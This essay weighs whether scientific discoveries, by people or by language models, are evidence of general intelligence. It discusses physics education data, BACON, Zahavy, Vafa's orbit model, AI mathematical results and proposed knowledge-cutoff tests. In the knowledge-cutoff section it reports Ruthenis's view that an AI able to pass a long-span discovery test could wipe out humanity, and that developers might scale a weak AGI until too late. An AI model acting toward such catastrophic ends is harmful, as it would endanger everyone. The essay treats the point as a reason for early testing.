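Luck also affects scientists who have every opportunity. Roberta Sinatra and colleagues (2016) found that a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to come at any point in the sequence of their papers. If great papers came mainly from growing skill, they should have come late. Each paper seems more like a draw in a lottery, with better odds for some scientists than others.

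Most people who have ever lived had no books, no laboratory and no free time. Trying and failing to make discoveries would be weak evidence that they lacked general intelligence, but they never tried, so their lack of discoveries isn't evidence of this.

### Whether geniuses have a different kind of mind

Evolution gives us a reason to think that geniuses have the same basic mental equipment as other people. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides pointed out in 1990 that a complex organ such as the eye depends on many genes working together, while sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation. Suppose a mental mechanism required 20 particular genes, each carried by half the population. Only about one person in a million (2^20) would have all 20, and that person's children would usually lack some of them. Natural selection could hardly build a mechanism that children so rarely inherited whole.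 Any complex mechanism that did evolve should therefore be present in nearly everyone.

If general intelligence is such a mechanism, Maxwell's achievements are evidence about his neighbours, because they had the same machinery, though his may have worked better. The argument is weaker if general intelligence appears when ordinary faculties become strong enough. In the analogy where each idea leads to *r* further ideas, one person's *r* could be just above 1 and another's just below, even if they have the same basic faculties. Maxwell's example can't rule this out, so Ruthenis needs evidence from people who are not geniuses.

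### Learning what few could invent

Schools teach people ideas that they could not have invented themselves. In 1545 the mathematician Gerolamo Cardano called negative solutions to equations "fictitious", and many able mathematicians distrusted them for another two centuries. Twelve-year-olds now subtract 7 from 3 with little difficulty. Most adults in rich countries also have some grasp of germs, inflation and probability.

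A sceptic would be partly right to reply that learning an abstraction is a different and lesser ability, because the teacher has done the hard part. But learning is still like making a discovery with a great many hints, because a teacher can't put a concept directly into a pupil's head. The pupil gets words and examples and has to work out the concept that fits them, as Carey's children do when they work out what the number words mean.

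If this is right, the same ability could make learning common and discovery rare. Suppose a discovery takes ten steps, and a typical person has a 50% chance of managing each one without help. Their chance of managing all ten is 0.5^10, or about 1 in 1,000. If a teacher supplies seven of the steps, the chance rises to 0.5^3, or 1 in 8, and someone who can keep retrying the other three will probably succeed before long. A person with a 90% chance at each step would make the discovery unaided 35% of the time. These numbers are also invented, and some steps in real discoveries may be impossible for most people. But the example shows that Maxwell could have been far more likely than his readers to make a discovery even if his ability differed from theirs only in degree.

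People who are not geniuses also invent things together. Pyers and Senghas studied one example, a new sign language that deaf children in Nicaragua created after schools brought them together in the late 1970s. Younger children made its grammar more systematic, for instance by using positions in space to show who did what to whom. Nobody had selected these children for their ability. The example is weaker evidence of general intelligence if humans have a specialised instinct for language, because the children may have invented only what that instinct prepared them to invent. Physics is therefore a better test, and physics teachers have collected a lot of data on how well ordinary students learn it.

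### What students believe about moving objects

According to Newton, if we ignore the air, gravity is the only force acting on a ball thrown straight up once it has left the hand. Many people think there is also an upward force from the throw, which gradually runs out. Medieval scholars had a similar theory and called this supposed push impetus.

The Force Concept Inventory, which physics teachers have used since 1992, consists of 30 multiple-choice questions about force and motion. They require almost no calculation, and the wrong answers include common beliefs. *Polarising questions in the Force Concept Inventory* (2021) analysed the answers of 353 first-year students in Johannesburg before they had been taught any mechanics at university. It followed up earlier work there, in which one common mistake was to include a force in the direction of motion. Such errors are not random, and *Exploring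 Pedagogical Content Knowledge of Physics Instructors and Teaching Assistants* (2013) treats a wrong answer as a strong alternative conception only if more than a third of students choose it.

University teaching helps less than one might hope. Researchers usually measure its effect by the share of the possible improvement that a class achieves:

normalised gain = (score after − score before) / (100% − score before)

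At the University of California, Davis, 898 students scored 31% on average before their course, when guessing would have given them about 20%. *Sixteen years of Collaborative Learning through Active Sense-making in Physics (CLASP)* (2012) reports that a course built around discussion gave them a normalised gain of 0.39, compared with about 0.24 in traditional lecture courses. Starting from 31%, those gains lead to these scores:

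Discussion: 31 + 0.39 × 69 = about 58%

Lectures: 31 + 0.24 × 69 = about 48%

So a typical class that had attended lectures on Newton's laws would still get more than half the questions wrong. The same students could still get good marks in an ordinary examination. *A three-year comparative study of dominant misconceptions among first-year physics students* (2023) points out that students can often do the calculations correctly without understanding the concepts. Some students who seem to have learned an abstraction have only learned which formula to use.

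These results are a real problem for the claim that almost everyone easily learns the abstractions of science. These were university students who had chosen or needed to take physics, and Newton's laws are more than 300 years old. The results would fit the view that evolution gave people a theory of motion that most of them can't replace.

However, the effect of teaching on the scores suggests a less pessimistic reading. *Secondary Analysis of Teaching Methods in Introductory Physics* (Von Korff, Archibeque and colleagues, 2016) collected published results for about 45,000 students in some 600 classes, including results from a similar test. Classes in which students discussed problems and did experiments gained significantly more than classes that only listened to lectures. Universities whose students had higher SAT scores started with higher physics scores but did not gain more. If students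 failed because they lacked some rare ability, the more selective universities should also have gained more. These results compare class averages, and an earlier study found that individual students with better SAT scores gained more, so ability probably matters within a class. But a change in teaching would not make such a difference if most students were unable to form the concept.

Mechanics is also an unusual subject, because people push and throw objects from infancy, and on Earth the old belief works quite well. A cart does stop when you stop pushing it. Students have to unlearn a belief that has served them all their lives, whereas they have no such theory of chemical bonds or compound interest. Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel (2012) found that even educated adults were slower and less accurate when judging scientific statements that conflict with childhood ideas. Apparently they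 had kept the old ideas and learned to overrule them. People can reason against their intuitions, as physicists do in quantum mechanics, but the test results show that most people have to work hard to do it even for a thrown ball.

### Where to set the bar

If most generally intelligent people never make a great discovery, a definition of general intelligence should not demand one. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, take this view in *Nature*. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argue that current language models are generally intelligent, and part of their case is that critics ask more of machines than of people. Johnson, who describes the article for the university, lists three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence:

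| Tier | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation |
| Expert | Gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent practical and creative reasoning |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs |

Chen and colleagues think that the best language models have reached the first two tiers, and that general intelligence does not require the third. In a passage that Daily Nous quotes, they add that we credit people with general intelligence on "much weaker evidence" than current models provide. They are right not to require the third tier, though "superhuman" is an odd name for revolutionary breakthroughs, which used to come only from humans. Even the expert tier is too much to require of people, since hardly anyone could win an olympiad medal.

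Great discoveries are still evidence of general intelligence, even if the definition doesn't require them. A person who speaks fluent Japanese has shown an ability to learn languages, but someone who speaks only English may have it too. Similarly, Maxwell's work is strong evidence that he had general intelligence, but the lack of such work is almost no evidence that other people don't. For them, the useful evidence is whether they can learn a science that is new to them and apply it to problems they haven't seen before. Most people can do this to some extent, although the physics tests show that a good exam mark doesn't prove it.

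However, a lower bar is also easier for narrow systems to pass. The textbook test was informative only because a non-general mind had a 0.1 chance of passing. If such a mind had already read a thousand textbooks on the same subject, along with the answers to most of the exercises, its chance might be 0.8, and a pass would have a likelihood ratio of only 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1. Few human students have prepared like that, but a language model may well have.

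## Whether a machine's discoveries show what a human's would

As with exam results, a discovery that would be good evidence of general intelligence in a human could be poor evidence of it in a language model, because of the model's training. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis imagines a discovery that combines an insight from physics with advanced knowledge of biology. Probably nobody is expert enough in both fields to see the connection, so a biologist would have to work out the physics from first principles, which takes real invention. A language model has learned from the literature of both fields and might only have to interpolate between two ideas it already has.

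The model's advantage is large. Suppose science has 10,000 specialities, which make about 50 million pairs. A model trained on the literature of every speciality covers all of these pairs. A scientist who has mastered three specialities covers three, so a million such scientists cover at most 3 million, or 6%.

Joining two distant fields doesn't always take much invention, even for a person. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist in Chicago with no medical training, read that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn cold and white, tend to have thick blood. Other papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, but the two groups of papers hardly cited each other. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help, and a small clinical trial later found some benefit. He and a colleague later wrote software that looks for such links.

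Google's AI co-scientist, a group of language-model agents that propose and rank hypotheses, produced a more impressive example in 2025. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years studying pieces of DNA that turn up in many species of bacteria. These pieces make their own protein shells, but to get into new cells they also need tails, which they take from viruses. The team had found, but not yet published, that the pieces can enter different species because they use tails from different viruses. Penadés asked the system how the pieces spread so widely, and after two days it ranked the same explanation first.

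New Scientist then reported that the team had published a 2023 paper on these pieces of DNA stealing tails, and that the system had access to it. Penadés told the magazine that all the parts of the answer were already in print and that the system had put them together. This is very close to what Ruthenis means by interpolation, since microbiologists already had the concepts of tails, shells and host species. But the human team also reached the hypothesis by combining those concepts, and then did the experiments that showed it was true.

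The model's advantage lowers the likelihood ratio, as prior reading did for the textbook test. Suppose, using invented numbers, a general mind has a 0.1 chance of making some discovery. If a narrower biologist has a 0.001 chance, the ratio is 100. If a narrower model has a 0.05 chance, because it has already learned both halves of the answer, the ratio is only 2. Much of the disagreement about machine discoveries is about how likely a narrower model is to make them.

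Ruthenis thinks interpolation can achieve a great deal. In his example, a model is told that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asked for 3 + vulpnftj. It answers 2, though it has almost certainly never seen this variable before. He supposes it has a ready-made procedure for variables and fills in the name and the value. More abstract procedures would let it solve equations or imitate any author's style in the same way. If someone invents a game to test it, the game may be so similar to several known ones that blending their strategies is enough.

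Ruthenis grants that a large enough stock of such procedures would amount to full general intelligence, but he thinks building one would be an extremely inefficient way to get there. In 2023 he put the chance that GPT-4 was already a weak AGI at under 2%. He also counted the lack of scientific breakthroughs by language models as some evidence for his view, an argument that is harder to make now. He admitted that we can't measure how close a problem is to known ones. Without such a measure, someone could explain away any discovery as interpolation after seeing it.

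### Judging a mind by what it does

Chen and colleagues complain about hypotheses that always predict failure just beyond what machines can currently do, and that move the predicted failure further out after each success. They think we should judge machines as we judge one another. In a passage quoted by Daily Nous, they say that we infer other people's understanding from their behaviour rather than by looking inside their heads. They add that no single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates. Johnson explains that they look for breadth (ability in many domains) and depth (strong performance within each).

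The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied in the comments on Daily Nous that how a system produces its behaviour is part of the evidence for whether it is intelligent. He imagined a huge look-up table containing a suitable reply to anything anyone could type. The table could pass every typed test, but only the people who filled it in would be intelligent.

Nobody could build this table. Even if messages were only 100 characters long and used 30 different characters, there would be 30^100, or about 5 × 10^147, possible messages, far more than the atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin says this doesn't matter, because the example only has to show that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. He adds that language models prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers and be much smaller than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which Chen and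 colleagues dispute.

Maudlin's analogy with fruit is more persuasive. In a grocery shop, you can usually tell at a glance that fruit grew on a plant. A glance wouldn't be enough if you knew that many people had spent a long time making objects that look like fruit. Similarly, engineers train language models to produce text like ours, so humanlike behaviour is weaker evidence in a model than in a person, or even in an alien that had evolved.

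This also explains why we credit people with general intelligence so readily. We have good reason to think that a stranger's mind works much like our own. If the odds that the stranger is generally intelligent start at 99 to 1, a short conversation is enough. For a machine that starts at 1 to 9, reaching 99 to 1 takes a likelihood ratio of 891, so it is reasonable to ask for more evidence, but three independent results with a ratio of 10 each would be enough. Another commenter asked Maudlin whether good enough performance could ever persuade him on its own, and he said no. His answer seems too strong, unless he thinks no behaviour is more likely to come from an intelligent machine than from an unintelligent one.

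New discoveries are also harder to explain with a look-up table than conversations are, because whoever writes the table can't include a proof that nobody has found yet. If a machine finds such a proof, the intelligence it took must be in the machine, in the earlier human work it relied on, or in both.

The philosopher Edward Feser rejects the whole approach, comparing AI to stage magic, which never becomes real magic however convincing the tricks are. This is a fair warning about conversation, where the aim may be only to seem intelligent. It works less well for science, because a correct proof is a real proof whether a person or a machine produced it. Feser can still deny that the machine understands the proof.

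*Turing cycles* (2026), another reply to Chen and colleagues, objects more to their question than to their argument and says they slip from discussing general intelligence to discussing AGI. It may be more useful to ask whether a particular discovery required a new abstraction and, if so, who or what supplied it.

### A program that rediscovered Kepler's law

Maudlin's point about process matters most when a person and a program make the same discovery. Kepler's third law relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the time it takes to go round. In the 1970s Pat Langley wrote a program called BACON, which could find this law from a table of numbers. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, include it among the early systems that found formulas in data. In a simplified version, BACON follows these rules:

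- If a quantity is constant, report it as a law.
- If two quantities rise together, divide one by the other.
- If one rises as the other falls, multiply them.

Here *D* is a planet's distance from the Sun, compared with the Earth's, and *P* is the length of its year in Earth years:

| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
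| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.447 | 0.324 | 3.089 | 1.000 |

*D* and *P* rise together, so the program divides *D* by *P*. *D*/*P* falls as *D* rises, so it multiplies them and gets *D*²/*P*. This rises as *D*/*P* falls, so it multiplies these two and gets *D*³/*P*², which is constant, as Kepler's third law states, apart from small errors in the data.

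BACON's success is almost no evidence of general intelligence, because anything that could follow three simple rules would have found the law in that table. Kepler's success is much stronger evidence. Langley gave BACON two columns of numbers that he already knew were related, whereas Kepler had to decide which quantities were worth comparing. Kepler looked for such a law for many years because he was convinced that the solar system had a hidden order.

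### Zahavy's jump

Choosing what to look for is also the hard part of discovery in Zahavy (2026), *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper by a researcher at Google DeepMind. He uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into three kinds, which Peirce illustrated with a bag of beans:

| Reasoning | Starting points | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans in this bag are white. These beans are from this bag. | These beans are white. |
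| Induction | These beans are from this bag. These beans are white. | All the beans in this bag are white. |
| Abduction | All the beans in this bag are white. These beans are white. | These beans are from this bag. |

Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abduction that produces new axioms. He calls this abduction "the jump", after a diagram in one of Einstein's letters in which a line jumps from experience to axioms before deduction begins.

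General relativity is his main example, because Einstein had very little evidence that a new theory was needed. Experiments had shown that gravity accelerates all bodies equally, to about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory already assumed this. The one known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, which turned by 43 arcseconds per century more than anyone could explain. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) Mercury orbits the Sun about 415 times in a century, so the discrepancy was about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit, or about one 12-millionth of a full circle. Astronomers suspected that an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan, caused it.

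Many AI researchers regard discovery as compression, the search for the simplest program that reproduces the observations. Zahavy argues that a system built on this principle would have had almost no error to correct and might well have added the hypothetical planet Vulcan. Einstein instead began with a conflict between theories. Gravity acted at a distance in Newton's physics, while electromagnetism worked through fields. In 1907 he also had what he called his happiest thought, that acceleration mimics gravity.

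Zahavy concedes that a modern language model could plausibly deduce general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. He says it might also detect the conflict between Newton's absolute time and the constant speed of light, much as it detects a bug in a program. He even counts the idea of modelling a theory of gravity on Maxwell's equations as deduction.

Zahavy thinks a machine could also have avoided Einstein's worst mistake. By 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly found the right equations, but they wrongly concluded that these would not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. Einstein took two more years to correct this. Zahavy suggests that current systems could find a bad assumption by testing different subsets of the premises. He lists seven requirements that Einstein set for his theory, which have only 2^7 = 128 subsets.

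After these concessions, the jump was mainly to take the equivalence of gravity and acceleration as an axiom. This was one of the great insights in the history of physics, but scientists had known since Galileo that all bodies fall alike. Einstein's achievement was to treat that as a principle instead of a coincidence. It isn't clear what in a language model's structure would prevent it from proposing the same thing.

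Zahavy's claim is also more plausible for some kinds of abduction than for others. Explaining the beans requires only a rule that everyone already knows. Language models do this kind of abduction whenever they suggest why a car won't start, and the AI co-scientist did it when it explained how DNA spreads between bacteria. Zahavy's argument depends on inventing a new rule, which is much harder, but hardly any humans have done that either.

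As a remedy, he proposes giving models a physical simulation of the world, because Einstein used thought experiments to connect symbols with bodily sensations. But Einstein's habits are weak evidence that everyone needs to work this way. Paul Dirac, for example, found his equation for the electron largely by looking for one with the right mathematical form, and the equation describes a kind of spin that nobody can feel or picture.

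### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Zahavy also cites an experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025), who asked whether a model that predicts the planets' movements well has learned the physics behind them. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*, the experiment bears on a central question about language models: whether they have a model of the world or are just good at predicting the next word.

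It is possible to predict an orbit perfectly without knowing about gravity. Suppose a planet moves at a steady speed round a circle centred on the Sun and that someone records its position at regular intervals. If it turns through an angle θ each time, then:

next position = 2 cos θ × current position − previous position

When θ is 60°, 2 cos θ is 1. A planet that goes from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.866) will next be at (0.5 − 1, 0.866 − 0), or (−0.5, 0.866), which is correct. The rule doesn't mention force or mass, and it needs a different constant for each planet. Newton's law covers every planet at once:

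force = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is the same everywhere.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on the positions of planets in a great many simulated solar systems. It became extremely accurate at predicting where planets would go next. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. A model that already used Newtonian mechanics should have learned this from a few examples, because the force follows directly from Newton's laws.

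The model's predictions of force were poor. Vafa and colleagues then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find out what law the predictions followed. They tried five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. When they applied symbolic regression to the predictions of a simpler method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law.

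Tests with the board game Othello suggested a reason. Models trained to predict legal moves tended to treat two different boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves. The orbit model may likewise have retained only what helped it predict the next position, rather than anything as general as a force.

The experiment is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't imply knowledge of the underlying law, but it is much weaker evidence about general intelligence. Kepler could predict orbits better than anyone before him, but he thought the Sun moved the planets by something like magnetism. If failing to find Newton's law showed a lack of general intelligence, Kepler would have lacked it too. The model was also small by current standards and was trained only on coordinates, while Kepler had learned geometry, watched objects fall and read about magnets.

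According to Chen and colleagues, quoted in a comment on Daily Nous, having a model of the world requires only the ability to answer questions about what would happen if circumstances were different. Vafa's transformer could predict where a planet would go from a different starting point, but it couldn't reliably predict the force. By this standard it had a model of orbits but not of gravity, so for science we also need to ask what range of questions a model can answer.

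### Physics in the reverse order

Shalyt and colleagues see a similar preference for prediction in AI's contributions to physics as a whole. They divide the human history of physics into three broad stages. Ancient astronomers predicted events from patterns, such as the fact that 235 lunar months last within about two hours of 19 years. Kepler and others then found equations that fitted the data, and Newton, Maxwell and Einstein found principles from which such equations follow.

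AI seems to have moved in the opposite direction. BACON and its successors produced explicit formulas, while the most prominent later systems, such as AlphaFold and the weather model GraphCast, make excellent predictions but give no formula. Shalyt and colleagues liken them to the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device whose gears could predict eclipses without representing gravity.

They present this as a trend in what researchers have chosen to build, not a law about what AI can do. The trend also depends on which systems are counted. Two of their own examples are papers from 2026, well after AlphaFold, in which language models helped to find formulas for particle collisions. They acknowledge that they also simplify the human history. Kepler thought he was giving a physical explanation, and Maxwell reached his equations with the help of vortices that he later abandoned.

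Shalyt and colleagues also sort discoveries into three categories, and allow that the boundaries are blurred:

| Category | What is new | Human examples | AI examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A solution, prediction or device | Transistors | Protein folding, weather prediction |
| B | An equation or law | Kepler's laws, the Standard Model of particle physics | A formula for the concentration of dark matter |
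| C | A mathematical framework or principle | Calculus, field theory | None |

Category C is close to what Ruthenis means by inventing a new abstraction. In July 2026 Shalyt and colleagues found no AI discovery that belonged in it. They disagree with Zahavy about the reason, because they see growing evidence that there is no fundamental limit on AI creativity. In their view, new ideas are easy to come up with, and the hard part is judging which are worth years of work. Great physicists have a feeling for this but rarely write down how they do it, so models have little to learn it from. Developers also train models to give answers that most people would find sensible, but a revolutionary idea looks wrong to most experts at first.

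This seems a better diagnosis than Zahavy's. Einstein worked on general relativity for eight years with little new data to explain, and a system that kept moving towards the expert consensus would probably have given up. But a model with too little persistence or judgement may just resemble an unadventurous physicist.

The empty box in Category C is also weak evidence about AI because, as Shalyt and colleagues recognise, fundamental physics may have few simple, testable revolutions left. Physicists have tried for decades to replace the Standard Model, whose main parts date from the 1970s, and have not succeeded. If thousands of generally intelligent people can go that long without a revolution, we shouldn't be surprised that AI systems haven't produced one in a few years.

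### Two conjectures and a list of open problems

Mathematics is a better place to look for new ideas from machines, because mathematicians can check a proof without waiting for an experiment. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On a square grid with a spacing of 1, each point away from the edges has four others one unit away, so there are about 2*n* pairs. A finer grid can give more pairs. With a spacing of 1/5, each point away from the edges has 12 others at distance 1, because 3² + 4² = 5². A spacing of 1/65 raises this to 36, or about 18*n* pairs on a large enough grid.

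Erdős showed that the number of pairs per point can keep growing in this way, though extremely slowly, and he conjectured that no arrangement could make this number grow much faster. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. According to Shalyt and colleagues, the model combined techniques from two different fields of mathematics.

That sounds just like Ruthenis's example of interpolation, but it also shows how much interpolation can involve. A model that has learned 10,000 specialities still has to choose among 50 million pairs, find the right technique in each of the two specialities and make the techniques work together. If it can do this for a problem that experts had studied for 80 years, it has a very useful and fairly general ability, even if it never invents a concept. The result is therefore stronger evidence of general intelligence in the comparative sense than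 of universality.

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that send each point to another by a polynomial formula. One such map sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). Subtracting the square of the second coordinate from the first undoes it. The Jacobian determinant, a number calculated at each point, measures how much a map stretches or shrinks a small region there. For the map above, the determinant is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever a polynomial map's determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the map.

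In July 2026 Anthropic's model Fable produced a counterexample. Such a claim is easy to check, because mathematicians only have to calculate the determinant and find two points that the map sends to the same place. Shalyt and colleagues say, however, that the construction was opaque at first, and that mathematicians later understood how it worked and generalised it in geometric terms. One of the papers they cite describes infinitely many counterexamples in three dimensions.

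If there is a new abstraction here, people may have contributed as much of it as Fable did. The model produced a formula, and mathematicians supplied concepts that explain why it works. By RAND's description, a discovery would count if it were an idea that, once explained, makes people say "I get it now" and helps them have further insights. The counterexample seems to meet this description only together with the human work that followed.

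Some claims of discovery involve no new result. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a website that lists questions posed by Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing ones in the literature. This was useful, but it showed skill at searching. Other results are new. Shalyt and colleagues cite a paper on Erdős problem 728 that writes up a proof by Aristotle, an AI system that works in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The check shows that a proof is correct, but not whether it contains a new idea.

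### Whether people also recombine what they know

The distinction between combining old ideas and inventing new ones is blurred in human science too. For general relativity, Einstein used the mathematics of curved space, which Bernhard Riemann had developed in the 1850s and other mathematicians had built on. Grossmann helped him learn it. Shalyt and colleagues put general relativity in Category C, but someone determined to call it interpolation could describe it as a combination of Riemann's geometry, Maxwell's idea of a field and Galileo's observation about falling bodies.

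Ordinary research depends even more on combining ideas. Brian Uzzi and colleagues (2013) looked at the references in 17.9 million papers to see which journals scientists cited together. Papers that drew mostly on very conventional combinations, along with a few unusual ones, were about twice as likely as others to be highly cited. Citations are a crude measure of importance, but the result suggests that successful scientists do a great deal of what Ruthenis attributes to language models.

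A statistical definition of interpolation doesn't help. In statistics, the word usually means estimating a value that lies between known examples. Suppose that a system has learned from 1,000 examples, each with *d* independent features. A new example lies within the range of the old ones on any single feature with a probability of 999/1,001, so:

P(within the range on every feature) = (999 / 1,001)^*d*

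This is 98% for 10 features, 14% for 1,000 and about 2 in a billion for 10,000. Language involves so many features that nearly every new question would count as extrapolation, and a model that answered them would trivially go beyond its data. Ruthenis must therefore be making a claim about concepts, and there is no such formula for those.

An alternative test is whether people could have stated the discovery in the vocabulary they had before it. Microbiologists could have stated the AI co-scientist's hypothesis in 2023, but nobody could have stated Maxwell's final laws in terms of the fluids and gears he began with. The test gives sensible answers about physics and biology but works badly in mathematics, where every new concept is defined in terms of older ones. The concept of a group, for example, takes only a few lines to define, but it changed algebra.

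In mathematics, a better sign is that other people use the concept for problems its inventor never considered, but that can take a long time. Max Planck introduced packets of energy in 1900 to get the right formula for the radiation from hot objects, and he regarded them as little more than a mathematical device. Five years later Einstein used them to explain how light knocks electrons out of metal, and they eventually became part of quantum physics. An observer in 1901 might reasonably have called Planck's work clever curve-fitting, and we could make the same mistake about a machine's recent discovery.

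## Testing machines on discoveries withheld from them

Nobody in 1901 could have known how much would come of Planck's packets of energy. Researchers can avoid that uncertainty by testing machines on old discoveries, whose consequences are now known. An ordinary language model's training data already describes these discoveries, so a knowledge-cutoff test uses a model that developers have trained without that information.

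Ruthenis described such a test in 2023 to the commenter who had asked how he knew that humans are generally intelligent. Developers would train an AI on everything people knew up to some date, then see whether it could make the discoveries people have made since. He doubted that they could choose a useful date. If the date is recent, the training data probably already contains most of the thinking behind each discovery, and the AI might only have to interpolate. If the test covers 1940 to 2020, interpolation surely won't be enough, but most people would fail too. He thought an AI that passed would already be capable of wiping out humanity. He accepted that some period in between should work but didn't see how anyone would find it.

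The commenter suggested removing a field from the training data instead of a period. For example, developers could filter out everything about complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computations need, and then give the AI the problems that led people to create the field. The commenter expected this to provide significant evidence, though not proof, and Ruthenis agreed that it was worth pursuing.

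They both had a practical reason to want such a test. Ruthenis had argued that a weak AGI would look like a very capable narrow system, so developers would keep making it more powerful until it was too late. A test that could detect general intelligence in a system no cleverer than a person would let developers study the system and correct their mistakes before making it more powerful.

Part of his dilemma comes from using the length of the period to measure difficulty. The three years from 1904 to 1906 include the discovery of special relativity, and many longer periods contain nothing comparable in physics. The 80-year test is also harder than anything a human scientist has done. James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953 using chemical results and X-ray photographs from the previous ten years. An AI trained only on material up to 1940 would have none of these.

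Developers could avoid this by moving the cutoff forward a year at a time. They would test the AI on the discoveries of 1941, let it read what people published that year, and then go on to 1942. Each task would then require only what some person or team did. Developers would still have to decide which discoveries needed more than interpolation.

### From Wolf's postscript to the Einstein Test

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested a similar test in a postscript to *The Einstein AI model* (2025). He would test a model on a recent discovery that it shouldn't know about, to see whether it starts asking the right questions. Wolf recalls that he was a straight-A student but a mediocre researcher, because he found it hard to question what he had learned, and he thinks language models have the same weakness. In his view, they mostly do "manifold filling", or filling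 gaps between things people already know, which is close to what Ruthenis means by interpolation.

*"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist* (2024) proposed tests in which an AI would have to infer from observations of the night sky that the planets orbit the Sun, or work out laws of motion inside the computer game Minecraft. In February 2026 Hassabis proposed a much harder test, in which a model trained on knowledge up to 1911 would have to discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

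Hassabis's cutoff of 1911 makes the test easier than it sounds, because Einstein published the idea that acceleration mimics gravity in 1907 and returned to it in a 1911 paper. Zahavy thinks language models can't make the jump to that idea, but a model with Hassabis's cutoff could read it in its training data. To challenge Zahavy's claim, a test would need training data that ends in 1906.

David Benrimoh, David Harel, Nace Mikus, Peter Stone and Ariel Rosenfeld set out a fuller procedure in *Communications of the ACM* in May 2026. They call it the Einstein Test:

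1. The developers give a testing team the system's design and training procedure.
2. A committee of experts then chooses a historical breakthrough and assembles the knowledge that people had before it. The system can train on this material and consult it later, but it must not have any other outside knowledge.
3. The team gives the system the problems that scientists of the time were trying to solve.
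4. The system can ask for experiments. The team supplies the results if people of the period had them or could have obtained them. If they could not, the system can suggest another approach, which the team has to carry out.
5. The system works until it gives an answer or gives up. It passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or better.

The committee chooses the breakthrough after the developers submit their design, so the developers can't prepare the system for a particular one. Benrimoh and his colleagues leave many other details open, including the time limit, the choice of experts and the number of breakthroughs a system should have to reproduce. They also admit it would be difficult to keep later knowledge out of the dataset and to decide whether an answer matches the discovery.

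The third step could easily give too much away. Benrimoh and his colleagues warn against this, but their own example for special relativity asks the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had observed time dilation in 1905. It is a surprising prediction of Einstein's theory, so asking a system to explain it would reveal much of the answer.

Formal equivalence is also a questionable standard. In 1904 Hendrik Lorentz published equations that, after some corrections by Henri Poincaré, are mathematically the same as those of special relativity. Lorentz still believed in the ether, a medium thought to fill space and carry light. A machine that reproduced the corrected equations and kept the ether might pass the test without having Einstein's idea. Wolf might not be satisfied even if the machine had the idea, because the testers would have supplied the question.

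### A model from 1900

Michael Hla has tried something like this on a small scale. He trained GPT-1900, a language model with 3.3 billion parameters, on about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text from before 1900. He then trained it further in physics and in answering questions.

Hla's prompts described observations that physicists of 1900 could not explain. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, his description of one version, mentions the photoelectric effect, the radiation from hot objects and radioactive decay. In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of metal only above a certain frequency, no matter how bright it is. The model had to explain why nineteenth-century physics failed. Some of its better answers included the idea that light consists of definite quantities of energy and the suggestion that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent.

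Hla doubts that these answers amount to discoveries, partly because the prompts contain hints. Physicists in 1900 were puzzled by many things, and a prompt about the photoelectric effect points the model to one that turned out to matter. This objection has limits, though. Lord Kelvin lectured that year on two "clouds" over physics that led to relativity and quantum theory, so a prompt that included everything he said would be fair.

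A more serious problem is that Hla used a modern language model as a judge. A judge trained on modern physics may give credit for vague remarks that happen to resemble it. If its scores also serve as rewards in training, they can teach the tested model the answer. Suppose one answer in a thousand mentions packets of light by chance. If the judge rewards those answers, the tested model will learn to mention packets more often, even without any evidence that they exist.

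The model could also be parroting. Newton thought that light consisted of particles, and nineteenth-century books often discussed his theory. A sentence about light coming in pieces could therefore be an echo of Newton. Einstein's idea had consequences that Newton's did not:

greatest energy of an escaping electron = *h* × frequency of the light − energy needed to escape

Here *h* is a constant. According to the formula, brighter light of the same colour should release more electrons but not faster ones. If the model could work this out and suggest an experiment to check it, its remark about quantities of energy would be much more impressive.

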